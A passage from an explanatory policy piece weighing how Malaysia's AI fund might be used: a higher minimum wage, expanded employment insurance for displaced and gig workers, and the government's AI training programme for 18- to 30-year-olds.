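A minimum wage increase can give a low-paid worker far more than a small dividend, and the employer pays for it. Someone who earns RM1,700 a month will get another RM3,600 a year when the minimum rises to RM2,000 in June 2027. That is 400 times a RM9 dividend. The finance ministry's estimates suggest that earlier increases led to few job losses, although the independent evidence is weaker.

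However, a higher minimum wage doesn't help people without an employer, whom Anwar should worry about most if AI replaces workers. It could also encourage some firms to buy software instead of hiring clerks. Malaysia can both raise the minimum wage and set up a fund, so these two policies compete much less than the others do.

### Insurance against losing a job

If the fund is meant to protect people from AI, the most direct use of the money is to pay those who lose their jobs. Malaysia has had employment insurance since 2018. Employers and workers pay small contributions, and laid-off workers can receive part of their old wage for up to six months. The AI fund could increase these benefits or make them last longer.

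Unemployment insurance works fairly well in the United States. In 1997 the economist Jonathan Gruber estimated that families' spending on food fell by about 7% when the main earner became unemployed, and that it would have fallen by about 22% without unemployment benefits. Longer benefits can also mean people take longer to find work, though some use the time to find a better job.

The fund should not try to work out which workers lost their jobs because of AI. A bank might close a branch because of software, falling profits and a new competitor all at once, and its cashiers would need help with the rent whatever the cause. The bigger gap in protection is among food-delivery riders, freelance designers and others without a regular employer. Many have little or no insurance, and AI could reduce their pay without making them officially unemployed.

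### Training

Training could raise people's earnings for the rest of their careers, far longer than a small cash payment would last. On 28 July 2026 Anwar announced an AI programme for Malaysians aged 18 to 30. From 31 August, those who finish approved courses can use mainstream AI software free for three months, according to Yicai's *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”* (2026). The courses cover AI safety, generative AI and cloud computing, and the government expected about 100,000 people to benefit in the first stage.

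The programme is probably cheap. If the software normally costs RM50 a month, three months would cost RM150 per person, or RM15 million for 100,000 people, and the government may have negotiated a discount. A designer who learns to do the work of two people could easily earn back the RM150.

No evaluation of the programme has appeared, and the first free subscriptions could not have run out before the end of November. Even a high completion rate would not show that the courses raised anyone's pay, because ambitious people are more likely to sign up and might have done well anyway. Three months may also be too short to change someone's career. The software companies will hope that users start paying when the free period ends.

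The age limit is a larger weakness. A 45-year-old bookkeeper has more to fear from AI than a student who grew up with it, but is too old to join. If the AI fund paid for training, it could offer older workers whose jobs were disappearing longer courses and some income while they studied. Split among 100,000 people, the money would come to RM2,900 each, which would cover a short course but not much of their living costs.
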